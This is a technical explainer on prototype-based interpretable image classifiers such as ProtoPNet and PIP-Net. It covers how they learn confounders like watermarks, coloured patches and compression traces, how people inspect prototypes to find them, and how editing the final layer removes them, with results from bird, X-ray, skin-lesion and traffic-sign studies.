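# Removing unwanted concepts from prototype-based interpretable image classifiers

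## How a prototype-based image classifier works and how it picks up unwanted concepts

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that classifies a photograph by comparing small regions of it with stored examples, called prototypes, that each correspond to a region of a training photograph. A bird species classifier, for example, might store the head of one training bird and the wing of another among its few prototypes for a species. It scores a new photograph by how closely its regions resemble the prototypes. Because the prototypes correspond to parts of real photographs, a person can look through them to check what the classifier relies on.

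Inspecting the prototypes sometimes reveals that the classifier relies on an unwanted feature. A prototype for a seabird may show open water, and a prototype for a lung disease may show a letter that a radiographer placed on the X-ray. A classifier that depends on such features can do well on test images from the same collection as its training images but fail on images from elsewhere. Removing an unwanted concept means editing the trained network so that the feature no longer affects its decisions, while keeping the useful features it learned.

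*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard design, called ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. The name is now also used loosely for the family of models that grew out of it. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) calls this family the dominant type of interpretable model in computer vision, though the two papers share several authors.

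### From photograph to class score

A ProtoPNet consists of a backbone, a prototype layer and a final layer.

The backbone turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors. Chen and colleagues took the convolutional layers of standard image networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-34, initialized them with weights pretrained on the large ImageNet photo collection, and added two small layers on top. A 224-by-224-pixel bird photograph becomes a 7-by-7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell. "Patch" means both a small region of the photograph and the vector that represents it.

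The prototype layer holds vectors of that same length. The original experiments used ten per class, which makes 2,000 for a data set of 200 bird species. The layer compares every prototype p with every patch q and computes an activation, a similarity score that depends only on the distance d between the two vectors:

act(p, q) = log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

The small positive constant ε keeps the score finite when the vectors coincide. With ε at 0.0001, the activation is 9.2 at distance 0, 4.6 at distance 0.1, 0.7 at distance 1 and 0.2 at distance 2. It falls steeply near the prototype and levels off farther away, so a near-copy scores many times higher than a loose resemblance. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) also describes an exponential alternative, exp(−γd²), which has a similar bell shape but never exceeds 1.

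For each prototype, the prototype layer keeps only the highest activation among the 49 patches of a 7 by 7 grid. This step, called max-pooling, gives each prototype one score for how strongly that part is present somewhere in the picture. A matching patch in a corner counts as much as one in the centre. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

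The final layer multiplies each activation a by a weight w and adds up the results, separately for each class y:

score(y) = w₁(y)·a₁ + w₂(y)·a₂ + … + wₘ(y)·aₘ

The classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of prototype activations, with no constant term. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. For a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the species' head prototype had an activation of 6.499 and its wing prototype 4.392, and the weighted sum gave the species the highest score.

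This transparency comes with little loss of accuracy. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNets were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary classifiers with the same backbone, and they were slightly more accurate with the two VGG backbones.

### Training and projection

Training runs in three stages, which developers can repeat in a cycle. During the gradient-descent stage, the backbone and the prototypes change together while the final layer stays fixed. In that layer, each prototype has a weight of 1 to its own class and −0.5 to every other class, so a close match with an auklet prototype raises the auklet score and lowers all the others. Chen and colleagues fixed the weights so that training would separate the feature vectors of different classes. If the vector of a patch from a gull photograph lies too close to a sparrow prototype, the gull score falls and the error grows,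 and training can only reduce the error by moving the vector and the prototype apart.

The quantity that this stage minimises has three terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · clustering + λ₂ · separation

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The clustering term is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of that image's class, averaged over all training images. It is low when every image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its class. The separation term is the same average computed with the prototypes of all the other classes, with a minus sign in front, so the loss falls as the nearest prototype from another class moves further away. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ weight the clustering and separation terms.

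After gradient descent, each prototype is an arbitrary vector that doesn't correspond to any image. The next step, projection, replaces it with the nearest patch from any training image of the same class, so the prototype becomes a piece of a real photograph. This shifts every activation slightly. Chen and colleagues proved that projection cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a short distance and the two highest scores are far enough apart. Their bound is loose. With ten prototypes per class, the scores must differ by at least about 14 points, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

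The last stage trains only the final layer and keeps the backbone and prototypes frozen. The optimiser minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights between each prototype and the classes it does not belong to, which pushes those weights from −0.5 towards 0. This is meant to reduce negative reasoning, such as classifying a bird as a sparrow because it lacks the marks of a gull. Because only the final layer changes, the problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

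### The explanation that users receive

For any prediction, a user can look at each prototype's contribution to the class score (its weight times its activation), the training photograph that projection took the prototype from, and a heatmap of where the prototype activated in the new photograph.

To draw the heatmap, the software takes one prototype's activations on all 49 patches, before max-pooling, and enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains all pixels at or above the 95th percentile of the map. Running the same procedure on the source photograph produces the picture that represents the prototype. The rectangle looks more exact than it is, because each patch vector in most of these networks depends on pixels from the whole image, as Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical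 Part Networks*.

### PIP-Net

A later design, *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), treats each channel of the backbone's output (each position in the feature vector) as a prototype, instead of using separate prototype vectors. A softmax across the channels makes them compete at every location, so that each patch ideally belongs to a single prototype. Max-pooling then gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1. A pretraining stage without class labels teaches the backbone to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. All classes share the prototypes, and the final layer connects them to classes with weights that are never negative and mostly zero. A prototype can therefore add evidence for a class but not subtract it, and an image that matches no prototype scores near zero for every class, which amounts to abstaining. On the 200 bird species,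 a PIP-Net with 768 channels used about 495 of them, and about four contributed to the score of the predicted class for a typical photograph. Because classes share prototypes, disabling one removes it from every class that used it.

### Why training favours confounders

A confounder is a feature that is correlated with a class in the training data but does not define the class. A watermark that appears only on pictures of horses is a confounder for "horse". Deciding which features define a class is a judgement about the task that cannot be made from the training data alone. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of snow, which is a fair clue to the class "winter" but irrelevant to "wolf".

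The ProtoPNet loss does not distinguish a confounder from a defining part, and a consistent confounder often does better on all three terms. Bontempelli and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which every training photograph of the crested auklet, a small seabird, contains an identical blue square and no other photograph does. If one auklet prototype comes to represent the square, every auklet photograph contains a patch that almost matches the prototype, so the clustering term for those photographs drops almost to zero, its minimum. The separation term does not penalize the prototype, because photographs of other species contain nothing that resembles the square.

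A prototype that matches the square also lowers the cross-entropy loss. With the fixed weights, an activation of a on the square adds a to the auklet score and subtracts 0.5a from every other class's score, which opens a gap of 1.5a. At the maximum activation of 9.2 (for ε = 0.0001), a single prototype opens a gap of almost 14 points. A prototype for a real body part is less effective. An auklet's head turns, falls into shadow, and disappears behind rocks, so its patches scatter in the feature space and their distance to any one prototype stays well above zero. The head also looks somewhat like those of related species, so some photographs of other classes come close to the prototype too.

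A confounder can be worth learning even if it doesn't appear in every image, because the clustering term requires only one close prototype per image. If half the photographs of a species show the sea behind the bird, a sea prototype can satisfy this term for that half while another prototype satisfies it for the rest.

Projection does not help either, because it finds the square in the training photographs of the same class and turns an approximate square prototype into an exact one. Chen and colleagues noticed background prototypes and used an automatic pruning step that can delete some of them. It targets prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, since these usually show background. This works for foliage that appears behind many kinds of birds, but it misses a background peculiar to one species, because the nearest patches of such a prototype all come from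 the right class, as they would for a good prototype.

### Confounders in bird photographs and medical images

Bontempelli and colleagues looked for natural confounders in CUB-200, the standard collection of bird photographs on which Chen and colleagues had developed ProtoPNet. They trained some networks on whole photographs and others on photographs with the background removed, then tested both on photographs whose backgrounds they had shuffled among the species. From the species on which the two groups' results differed most, they selected the five most confounded. An unmodified ProtoPNet had learned branches as a prototype for two of these species and the sky for a third. For another species, a sea prototype appeared after a round of corrections. The experiment shows that a standard data set contains such confounders, but because it deliberately selected bad cases, it doesn't show how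 common they are across all 200 species. Chen and colleagues had mostly trained on photographs cropped to the bird, which removes much of the background.

The best-known medical case concerns COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of detector that several teams had published early in the pandemic. The usual training set combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from figures in scientific publications and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore coincided perfectly with the diagnosis, which the researchers call near worst-case confounding. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that this lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning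 any true disease pathology".

The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Maps of the influential pixels often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, along with arrows and other annotations. To test whether the markers affected predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. The effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. They warn that testing at another hospital does not expose every such dependence. For instance, patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both data sets they examined, so a detector could rely on it in either.

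Their detectors were ordinary networks without prototypes, so establishing what the detectors relied on required pixel maps, image-generating networks and manual swaps. When Bontempelli and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on the same X-rays, confounders appeared among its prototypes, where a person could see them.

PIP-Net is trained differently, but it can also pick up unwanted concepts. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained a PIP-Net on photographs of skin lesions from a public collection in which half of the benign images, and none of the malignant ones, contain coloured calibration patches. The network classified 94.1% of the test images correctly, including every benign image with a coloured patch. However, 43 of its prototypes related to the patches, meaning that at least a fifth of the places where each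 prototype appeared overlapped with a patch. When the researchers pasted coloured patches into the malignant test images, accuracy on those images fell from 67% to 9.1%. In a clinic, a coloured patch beside a malignant lesion could have led the network to classify it as benign. The overall test accuracy did not reveal this problem because the test set had the same bias as the training set.

The same team found a subtler case in hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 activated only on one camera view, which the hospital uses in the emergency room for patients who cannot move. Immobility is associated with a broken hip, so the view helps predict fractures and would do so at any hospital that uses it in the same way. But the choice of view is not a property of the bone, so it is a confounder if the network is meant to detect the fracture itself.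 It might be worth keeping if the aim is only to predict which patients have one.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. A small network distinguishes crested auklets from Laysan albatrosses with two prototypes per class. The auklet prototypes are a head and the blue square from the training photographs, and the albatross prototypes are a beak and a wing. The weights have their initial values of 1 and −0.5. The network receives a photograph of an albatross that also contains a blue square.

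| Prototype | Activation | Contribution to auklet score | Contribution to albatross score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auklet: head | 0.3 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Auklet: blue square | 4.6 | +4.60 | −2.30 |
| Albatross: beak | 2.0 | −1.00 | +2.00 |
| Albatross: wing | 1.5 | −0.75 | +1.50 |
| **Total** | | **3.15** | **1.05** |
| **Total without the square** | | **−1.45** | **3.35** |

The network predicts "auklet" with a softmax probability of 89%. The beak and the wing match reasonably well and the auklet head hardly at all, but the square matches almost exactly, so it outweighs the beak and the wing. Without the square prototype, the same activations give "albatross" with a probability of 99%.

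The negative weights make the error larger but don't cause it. If the last training stage had brought them to 0, the classifier would still wrongly choose the auklet, by 4.9 to 3.5. Without the square, it would correctly choose the albatross, by 3.5 to 0.3. The reverse error also occurs when an auklet photograph has no square, because the square prototype then adds nothing to the auklet score and the head alone may not be enough for the auklet to win.

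### What makes these networks editable

The final layer takes only the prototype activations as input, so something in a photograph can change a class score only by changing the activation of a prototype with a non-zero weight. A confounder therefore affects the output only if a prototype picks it up, and Bontempelli and colleagues base their editing method on this observation. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, lists the same restriction among the reasons researchers regard ProtoPNet as interpretable.

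An ordinary image classifier also ends in a linear layer, but the inputs to that layer are hundreds of numbers without agreed meanings, and a concept such as "blue square" may be spread over many of them. In a ProtoPNet, each input corresponds to a prototype that can be shown as a picture. A person who recognises the square in one of these pictures knows which column of weights to change. Setting that column to zero produces the bottom row of the table for this photograph and also stops the prototype from influencing the classification of any other photograph.

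Besides changing the weights, further training can move the prototype vector away from the square, or change the backbone so that squares no longer produce distinctive features. Setting a prototype's weights to zero guarantees only that this one prototype no longer affects the classification. The skin-lesion network had 43 prototypes related to the same coloured patches, and a patch vector on a bird's wing may contain some information about a square elsewhere in the picture. According to Donnelly and colleagues, users can easily spot flaws in a ProtoPNet, but the usual fix, retraining with added constraints, is slow and may fail to remove them.

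## Finding the prototypes that encode an unwanted concept

Removing a confounder from a ProtoPNet starts with finding the prototypes that respond to it. Usually, a person looks at the training images that activate each prototype most strongly, with the activated area highlighted, and judges whether that area is relevant.

### The inspection step

ProtoPDebug, the editing method of Bontempelli and colleagues, begins every round of corrections with such an inspection. For each prototype, the software ranks the training images by activation and keeps the top five, or the top ten in the experiment on chest X-rays. It leaves out the rotated and skewed copies used in training, because otherwise the top five might all be copies of one image. It then outlines the most strongly activated area on each image, and a person decides whether that area shows a relevant part or a confounder.

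A single image, such as the one from which projection took the prototype, is often ambiguous because even a small patch contains several things. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a photo collection in which 15 to 20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. One prototype for "horse" came from a picture of a horse galloping on grass, and its heatmap covered the lower left corner, which contained both grass and the watermark. The heatmap did not show which of the two had driven the activation. More pictures can help distinguish them. If the other highlighted patches show lettering on sand, snow and tarmac, the prototype responds to the lettering.

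This comparison works because a prototype's closest patches usually share one feature. Chen and colleagues found that one prototype's closest patches all showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's all showed the yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. The comparison fails when two features always occur together. If every photograph of a seabird shows a white wing against dark water, five patches showing the wing's edge are equally consistent with a prototype for the wing and one for the water.

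Bontempelli and colleagues had a further reason to rely on several images. They switched off projection in their experiments because it pulled prototypes towards the confounders, so their prototypes did not correspond to a patch of any particular photograph. The most activated images were the only way to see what the prototypes represented.

### How well laypeople flag confounded prototypes

Bontempelli and colleagues tested the procedure with laypeople recruited through the online platform Prolific, who inspected the network's two prototypes for each of five bird species. Participants saw one highlighted patch at a time and chose whether it covered some part of the bird or "exclusively (or very nearly so) the background". If a heatmap had several separate peaks, each peak was a separate question, and the software discarded patches smaller than 200 pixels. A new group of ten people judged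 the patches in each round, and a patch counted as a confounder if at least 80% of them assigned it to the background. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the network to avoid the flagged patches.

| Round | Background | Part of the bird | No 80% majority | Total patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 73 | 5 | 97 |
| Second | 6 | 63 | 5 | 74 |
| Third | 3 | 73 | 2 | 78 |

Participants took 6 seconds per image on average and agreed with one another 96% of the time. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, and the researchers paid a bonus to participants whose answers matched the others'. But the question was so simple that the majority was probably right nearly every time.

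The wording made it easy for a prototype to count as good. A patch of sea with a wingtip in it counts as "some part of the bird", so the vote identifies prototypes that show only background but misses mixed ones. The rule for accepting a prototype was also lenient, because it used only the image with the highest activation. The procedure could therefore end after the third inspection even though participants had still assigned three patches to the background.

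Each participant spent about ten minutes on the 97 patches of the first round, or roughly a minute per prototype. At that pace, one person would need about 25 hours to inspect a network with 1,500 prototypes, and a vote among ten people would take about 250 hours of work in total.

When Bontempelli and colleagues flagged confounders in medical images for their COVID-19 classifier, they did the work in their own laboratory and marked only obvious ones, such as areas outside the body or on the arms and elbows. They acknowledge that deciding which parts of the lungs should matter would take a domain expert.

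Donnelly and colleagues asked laypeople to search a much larger set of prototypes. They pasted a coloured square into every training photograph of 100 bird species, at a random position and in a different colour for each species, and left the photographs of another 100 species unaltered. Each square was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the image. From the networks they trained on these photographs, they chose one with a large gap between training and validation accuracy, because the gap suggested that it relied on the squares. The network had 1,509 prototypes. The researchers judged 27 of them clearly confounded, because each one's bounding box lay entirely on a square and its three most similar training patches were also squares.

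Participants, again from Prolific, had to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a colour patch. They earned $15 an hour, plus a $10 bonus if they found all the errors within 30 minutes. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20, either for finding no more than two of the 27 prototypes or for removing more than two prototypes that came from photographs without a square. The remaining 31 removed 80.8 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 44.6, and took an average of 33.6 minutes. Four earned the bonus.

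At most 27 of the average user's 80.8 removals could have been on the researchers' list, so at least 66% were not. This may be partly because the list omits prototypes whose box lies mostly but not entirely on a square. Donnelly and colleagues later examined the choices of one user who had found all 27, this time counting a prototype as confounded if a square covered more than half of its box. By that standard, the user had missed seven, so the network had at least 34 confounded prototypes.

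Wrong removals probably explain much of the rest. The same user had also removed prototypes that did not focus on squares, and the rejection rule would have caught few such mistakes. It counted a removal as wrong only if the prototype came from a photograph without a square, so a user could remove any number of prototypes of heads and wings from the 100 species with squares and still pass. The instructions threatened to withhold payment for more than two wrong removals of any kind, which gave users a reason to be careful. Many may have understood "focused on a colour patch" more broadly than the researchers did. The average number of removals does not show how much each explanation contributes, because it combines correct and wrong removals. The extra removals did little harm in this network, whose accuracy hardly changed when the researchers' own method carried out the removals.

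The researchers rejected 39% of the people who completed the task, which makes the remaining participants look more capable than an unselected group would. They could identify whom to reject only because they had planted the squares themselves. A hospital that suspects a confounder in its classifier has no list of correct answers for screening its inspectors. Participants also needed to find only three of the 27 to be accepted. The study is good evidence that many laypeople can find some conspicuous squares among 1,509 prototypes, but weak evidence that any one person will find nearly all of them.

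Several differences may explain why the two studies give such different impressions. Bontempelli and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about each patch and pooled ten answers, which cancels out individual mistakes. The Duke participants searched alone, and fewer than 2% of the prototypes were on the researchers' list, whereas about 20% of the patches in the first round of the other study showed background. If the Duke participants looked at every prototype, they spent little more than a second on each, too little to compare several images. Voting on each patch is more reliable, but it takes more work as the number of prototypes grows.

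### Context outside the highlighted area

Even a careful inspector sees only what the heatmap highlights. When the software enlarges the 7-by-7 grid, it treats each cell as if it described only the 32-by-32-pixel square at the same position in the photograph. But a cell's receptive field, the set of pixels that can influence it, is usually the whole image. Of the networks from earlier work that Carmichael and colleagues compared, VGG-19 has the smallest receptive field, and even that averages about 70% of the image.

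They also point out that the enlargement doesn't account for how the network is built. A network that flipped its grid along the diagonal before the prototype layer could classify exactly as well as before, but every heatmap would highlight the wrong place. Real networks don't do this, and features usually stay near the pixels they describe, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

A receptive field sets only an upper limit on what can influence a cell. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure how much the surroundings can influence a prototype's activation. For each test photograph of a bird, they take the most activated prototype and draw a box around the top 10% of its heatmap. An algorithm then alters only the pixels outside the box, in small steps chosen to lower the prototype's activation.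 If the activation depended only on the pixels inside the box, these alterations would not affect it.

Their benchmark reports four quantities:

- the shift of the box, computed as 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes (their shared area divided by their combined area);
- the relative drop in the prototype's activation;
- the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake it;
- the change in the network's accuracy.

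In one illustration, a prototype's activation fell by 75% although every pixel in its box stayed the same. The algorithm searches for the most damaging changes, so the benchmark measures a worst case. It shows that a prototype with its box on the bird can depend on the background, but not how strongly it does so in ordinary photographs.

Gautam and colleagues found such a dependence without any adversarial search. They added a yellow square resembling a sticky note to every training image of a stop sign, then trained a ProtoPNet on five classes of traffic signs, with ten prototypes per class. None of the ten stop-sign prototypes had a heatmap clearly centred on the square, though two seemed to cover part of it. The researchers then disabled the prototypes one at a time and in pairs. Accuracy on stop signs with the square fell only when they disabled at least one of those two prototypes, and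 it fell furthest when they disabled both.

| State of the network | Accuracy on stop signs with the square | Accuracy on stop signs without it |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 100% | 6.5% |
| Two suspected prototypes removed | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Final layer retrained after the removal | 88.8% | 38.2% |

Retraining the final layer restored most of the confounder's effect. This step does not change the prototypes, so the remaining eight must already have responded to the square. Their weights had been too small for this to show while the two suspect prototypes dominated. Someone who relied on the heatmaps would have removed only those two and considered the network repaired.

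The researchers repeated the experiment with the square in only half of the stop-sign training images. The resulting network recognised 94.6% of stop signs without the square and all of those with it, so its accuracy gave little sign of a problem. But the more detailed maps that Gautam and colleagues developed for the purpose indicated that all ten stop-sign prototypes responded to the square, seven of them strongly. The ordinary heatmaps for the same test image highlighted broad areas beside the square.

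These findings also suggest that the Duke study's count of 27 prototypes may be too low. The researchers identified these prototypes by the position of the bounding boxes, which misses any prototype that responds to a square from a distance. Some removals that look like false alarms may therefore have been of prototypes that responded to the squares.

### Confounders that have no location

A better map could reveal a confounder that occupies a particular place, such as a blue square or a patch of sky, but other confounders are spread over the whole image. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, created one by heavily JPEG-compressing the photographs of 100 bird species chosen at random from 200. The compression leaves traces that people barely notice. Such a difference in compression could easily arise when a data set combines pictures from several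 sources.

| Backbone | Accuracy with the same compression as in training | Accuracy on the original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks depended on the compression, but their explanations did not reveal it. In the published examples, the heatmaps for compressed photographs matched prototypes to sensible parts of the bird. When the researchers used the uncompressed version of the same photograph, the similarity scores dropped sharply, and other prototypes often ranked highest. The networks were responding to a combination of the body part and the compression traces, but a heatmap can show only where that combination is. A person checking the heatmaps would therefore see an ordinary part of a bird and could not tell from them that there was an unwanted concept to remove.

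Hoffmann and colleagues also showed that the highlighted location is easy to manipulate. They added faint noise to a photograph, changing no colour value by more than 8 of its 255 levels, to make a chosen prototype activate somewhere else. In one example, a prototype for a bird's head activated on the stomach instead, more strongly than it had on the head, and the network still named the right species. They then tried this on each of the five most activated prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93% with a ResNet-34. Photographs do not acquire such noise by accident, so we can't infer much from this result about everyday heatmap errors. But it does show that two patches can be close together in the network's feature space without looking alike to a person.

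Training on adversarially altered images reduced the success rate of the relocation attack to 34% for ResNet-18 and 27% for ResNet-34, but lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points. The remedy for the JPEG confounder, compressing half of the training images at random regardless of species, worked much better. Accuracy on the original photographs rose to between 76% and 78%, and the similarity scores became steadier, though not completely stable. However, someone has to know about the compression beforehand to use this remedy, and inspecting the prototypes would not have revealed it.

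### More accurate maps and narrower features

The detailed map of Gautam and colleagues, called Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), traces a prototype's activation back through the network. It assigns the whole activation to the grid cell with the best match and divides it among the numbers in that cell's vector, giving more to those closest to the corresponding numbers in the prototype. It then works backwards through the layers to the pixels. In its basic form, the rule for each step is

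Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zⱼ is its total input, and zᵢⱼ is the part of that input from unit i in the layer below. Each unit thus divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to how much each contributed to its input. For the horse prototype, PRP placed most of the relevance on the letters of the watermark and little on the grass.

PRP maps are estimates, and Carmichael and colleagues tested them on ProtoPNets with two different backbones. They started from an image of random pixels and restored the real photograph's pixels in the order a map ranked them, highest first. The better the map, the fewer pixels it should take to restore the prototype's original activation. On a shortened ResNet-18, this took 25% of the pixels with PRP and 97% with the ordinary heatmap. On a shortened ResNet-50, it took 100% with PRP and 98% with the ordinary heatmap,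 so PRP had no advantage there. This weakens the claim that all ten stop-sign prototypes responded to the square, which rests on PRP maps. The return of the confounder after retraining is the stronger evidence because it does not depend on any map.

Carmichael and colleagues propose an alternative, PixPNet, which changes the network as well as the map. It takes the feature vectors from an earlier layer of the backbone, where each vector depends on fewer pixels. To draw the map, the software calculates the exact receptive field of every cell and gives each pixel the highest activation among the cells that pixel can influence. The table lists results for uncropped bird photographs.

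| Backbone and cut-off | Average receptive field | Classification accuracy | Pixels to restore activation, ordinary heatmap | Pixels to restore activation, PixPNet map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |

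With a receptive field of about 10% of the image, a prototype that matches a cell on a bird's head cannot respond to a watermark in a distant corner, regardless of what the network has learned. None of the other remedies guarantees this. However, accuracy falls by a few points, from 81.8% for a PixPNet whose cells depend on the whole image to 75.3% for the narrowest version in the table. A narrow receptive field also does not protect against compression traces, which are present in every small region.

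Sacha and colleagues keep the backbone and change the training. Each training image passes through the network twice, the second time with everything masked except the area where a randomly chosen prototype of the correct class activated most. An additional loss term penalises any difference between the prototype's two activation maps, so the network learns to rely on the visible area. They also use random masking, which covers one to six rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. Both measures can be added to existing prototype networks, and the researchers report that they reduce the misalignment. But unlike a limit on the receptive field, the penalty only discourages the use of distant pixels.

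Heatmap errors can also carry over into the edit. ProtoPDebug cuts its example of the unwanted concept out of the highlighted box, so if the box is in the wrong place, the network learns to avoid the wrong thing. A direct check is to compare predictions on pairs of images that differ only in the suspected concept. For the stop signs, this comparison showed that the repair had failed, since accuracy was 88.8% with the square and 38.2% without it. Nothing in the heatmaps of the remaining eight prototypes had looked suspicious. Nauta and colleagues ran a similar check by pasting coloured patches beside malignant skin lesions. The check works only for a concept that someone already suspects and can add or remove. Hoffmann and colleagues could compare compressed with uncompressed photographs only because they had compressed them themselves.

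## Removing prototypes by changing only the final layer

The quickest way to act on a list of confounded prototypes is to change only the weights in the final layer, leaving the backbone and prototypes as they are. Donnelly and colleagues compare three versions of this edit. Zeroing sets all of an unwanted prototype's weights to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Hard removal also sets them to 0, then refits the remaining weights on the training data. A penalised refit lets every weight change, with a penalty to keep the unwanted prototype's weights small.

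### The three edits on the bird classifier

Zeroing takes almost no time, because the software only overwrites a few numbers, but the remaining prototypes may give the class too little support. In the example with the auklet and the albatross, setting the square's weights to 0 corrected the classification of the albatross photograph that contained a blue square. The same change can cause the network to misclassify an auklet photograph without a square. If the auklet head prototype has an activation of 0.6 and the albatross beak and wing prototypes have activations of 0.9 and 0.5, the auklet score is 0.6 − 0.45 − 0.25 = −0.1 and the albatross score is −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.1. The network then classifies the bird as an albatross, with a probability of 77%.

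The unedited network makes the same mistake, but it recognises this auklet when the picture contains a square. After zeroing, it no longer does. The table lists the auklet score first and the albatross score second, with every square assumed to have an activation of 4.6.

| Final layer | Auklet with square | Auklet without square | Albatross with square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 4.5 / −1.2, right | −0.1 / 1.1, wrong | 3.15 / 1.05, wrong |
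| Square's weights set to 0 | −0.1 / 1.1, wrong | −0.1 / 1.1, wrong | −1.45 / 3.35, right |
| Head's auklet weight also raised to 4 | 1.7 / 1.1, right | 1.7 / 1.1, right | −0.55 / 3.35, right |

Hard removal automatically makes the kind of adjustment shown in the last row. With the prototypes fixed, refitting the final layer is the same convex problem as the last stage of ordinary training, so the optimiser finds the best weights for the remaining prototypes.

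A penalised refit gives less control than hard removal. The optimiser minimises the cross-entropy plus a factor λ times the absolute size of the unwanted weights, so a weight stays at 0 only while the penalty outweighs the benefit of using it. Suppose that raising the square's weight from 0 to 0.1 would lower the cross-entropy by 0.02. With λ at 0.1, the penalty would grow by only 0.01, so the optimiser would raise the weight. The better a confounder predicts the class, the larger the penalty has to be, and users most want to remove strong confounders. When Donnelly and colleagues used this method to remove more and more prototypes from the same network, the total weight on the supposedly removed ones kept growing. Hard removal prevents this because the optimiser cannot change the unwanted weights.

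### The argument that these edits are fragile

Bontempelli and colleagues argue that deleting a confounded prototype is a poor repair even when the final layer is refitted. They write that when a confounder is strong, the network relies mainly on the prototype for it, and the other prototypes are of low quality, separate the classes badly and have low weights. Refitting on the remaining prototypes then typically gives poor predictions.

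This can happen because once the square prototype has brought the training loss on auklet photographs close to its minimum, little error remains to drive improvement in the head prototype. Refitting the final layer can give the head prototype a larger weight, but it can't make the prototype more selective. If auklet heads and albatross heads activated it equally, a larger weight would raise the auklet score by the same amount on photographs of both birds.

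Retraining the remaining prototypes, perhaps together with the backbone, risks relearning the concept that was removed. The training photographs still contain the squares, so another auklet prototype can lower the loss by moving towards them, just as the deleted one did. Bontempelli and colleagues raise the same objection to iProto-TREX, a prototype network for text that lets users remove and swap prototypes but does not penalise relearning what they removed.

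A third weakness arises even without new prototypes. Refitting on confounded data raises the weights of any remaining prototypes that carry the confounder, because they still predict the class. This brought the yellow square back in the stop-sign experiment of Gautam and colleagues.

Simply setting the removed prototypes' final-layer weights to zero may be enough if the network's other prototypes represent the relevant features well.

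### Disabling prototypes in medical classifiers

Nauta and colleagues edited the final layer of a PIP-Net for skin lesions because the main alternative, a loss term that steers the network away from irrelevant areas, would require physicians to mark those areas on many images. They set the weights of all 43 prototypes related to the coloured patches to zero and did not refit the model.

| Test images | Accuracy of original network | Accuracy after disabling |
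|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| All without coloured patches | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Benign, with patches | 100% | 99.9% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with patches pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

After the edit, the pasted patches lowered accuracy on the malignant images by only 3.6 percentage points, or about 13 of the 361 images. The remaining drop could come from prototypes that respond to coloured patches but fell below the researchers' threshold of 20% overlap, or from patches that cover informative parts of the image, and these results are not enough to tell which.

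The edited network classified 99.9% of benign images with patches correctly, even though it found only 2.6 relevant prototypes in such an image on average, compared with 13.6 for the original network. This is the more interesting result, because the fragility argument implies that accuracy on these images should suffer. PIP-Net's pretraining may be part of the reason it didn't. Pretraining uses no class labels, so at that stage a feature that predicts the class cannot keep the network from learning others. The edit did lower accuracy on benign images without patches from 95.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy on malignant ones rose, as one would expect after removing evidence for "benign".

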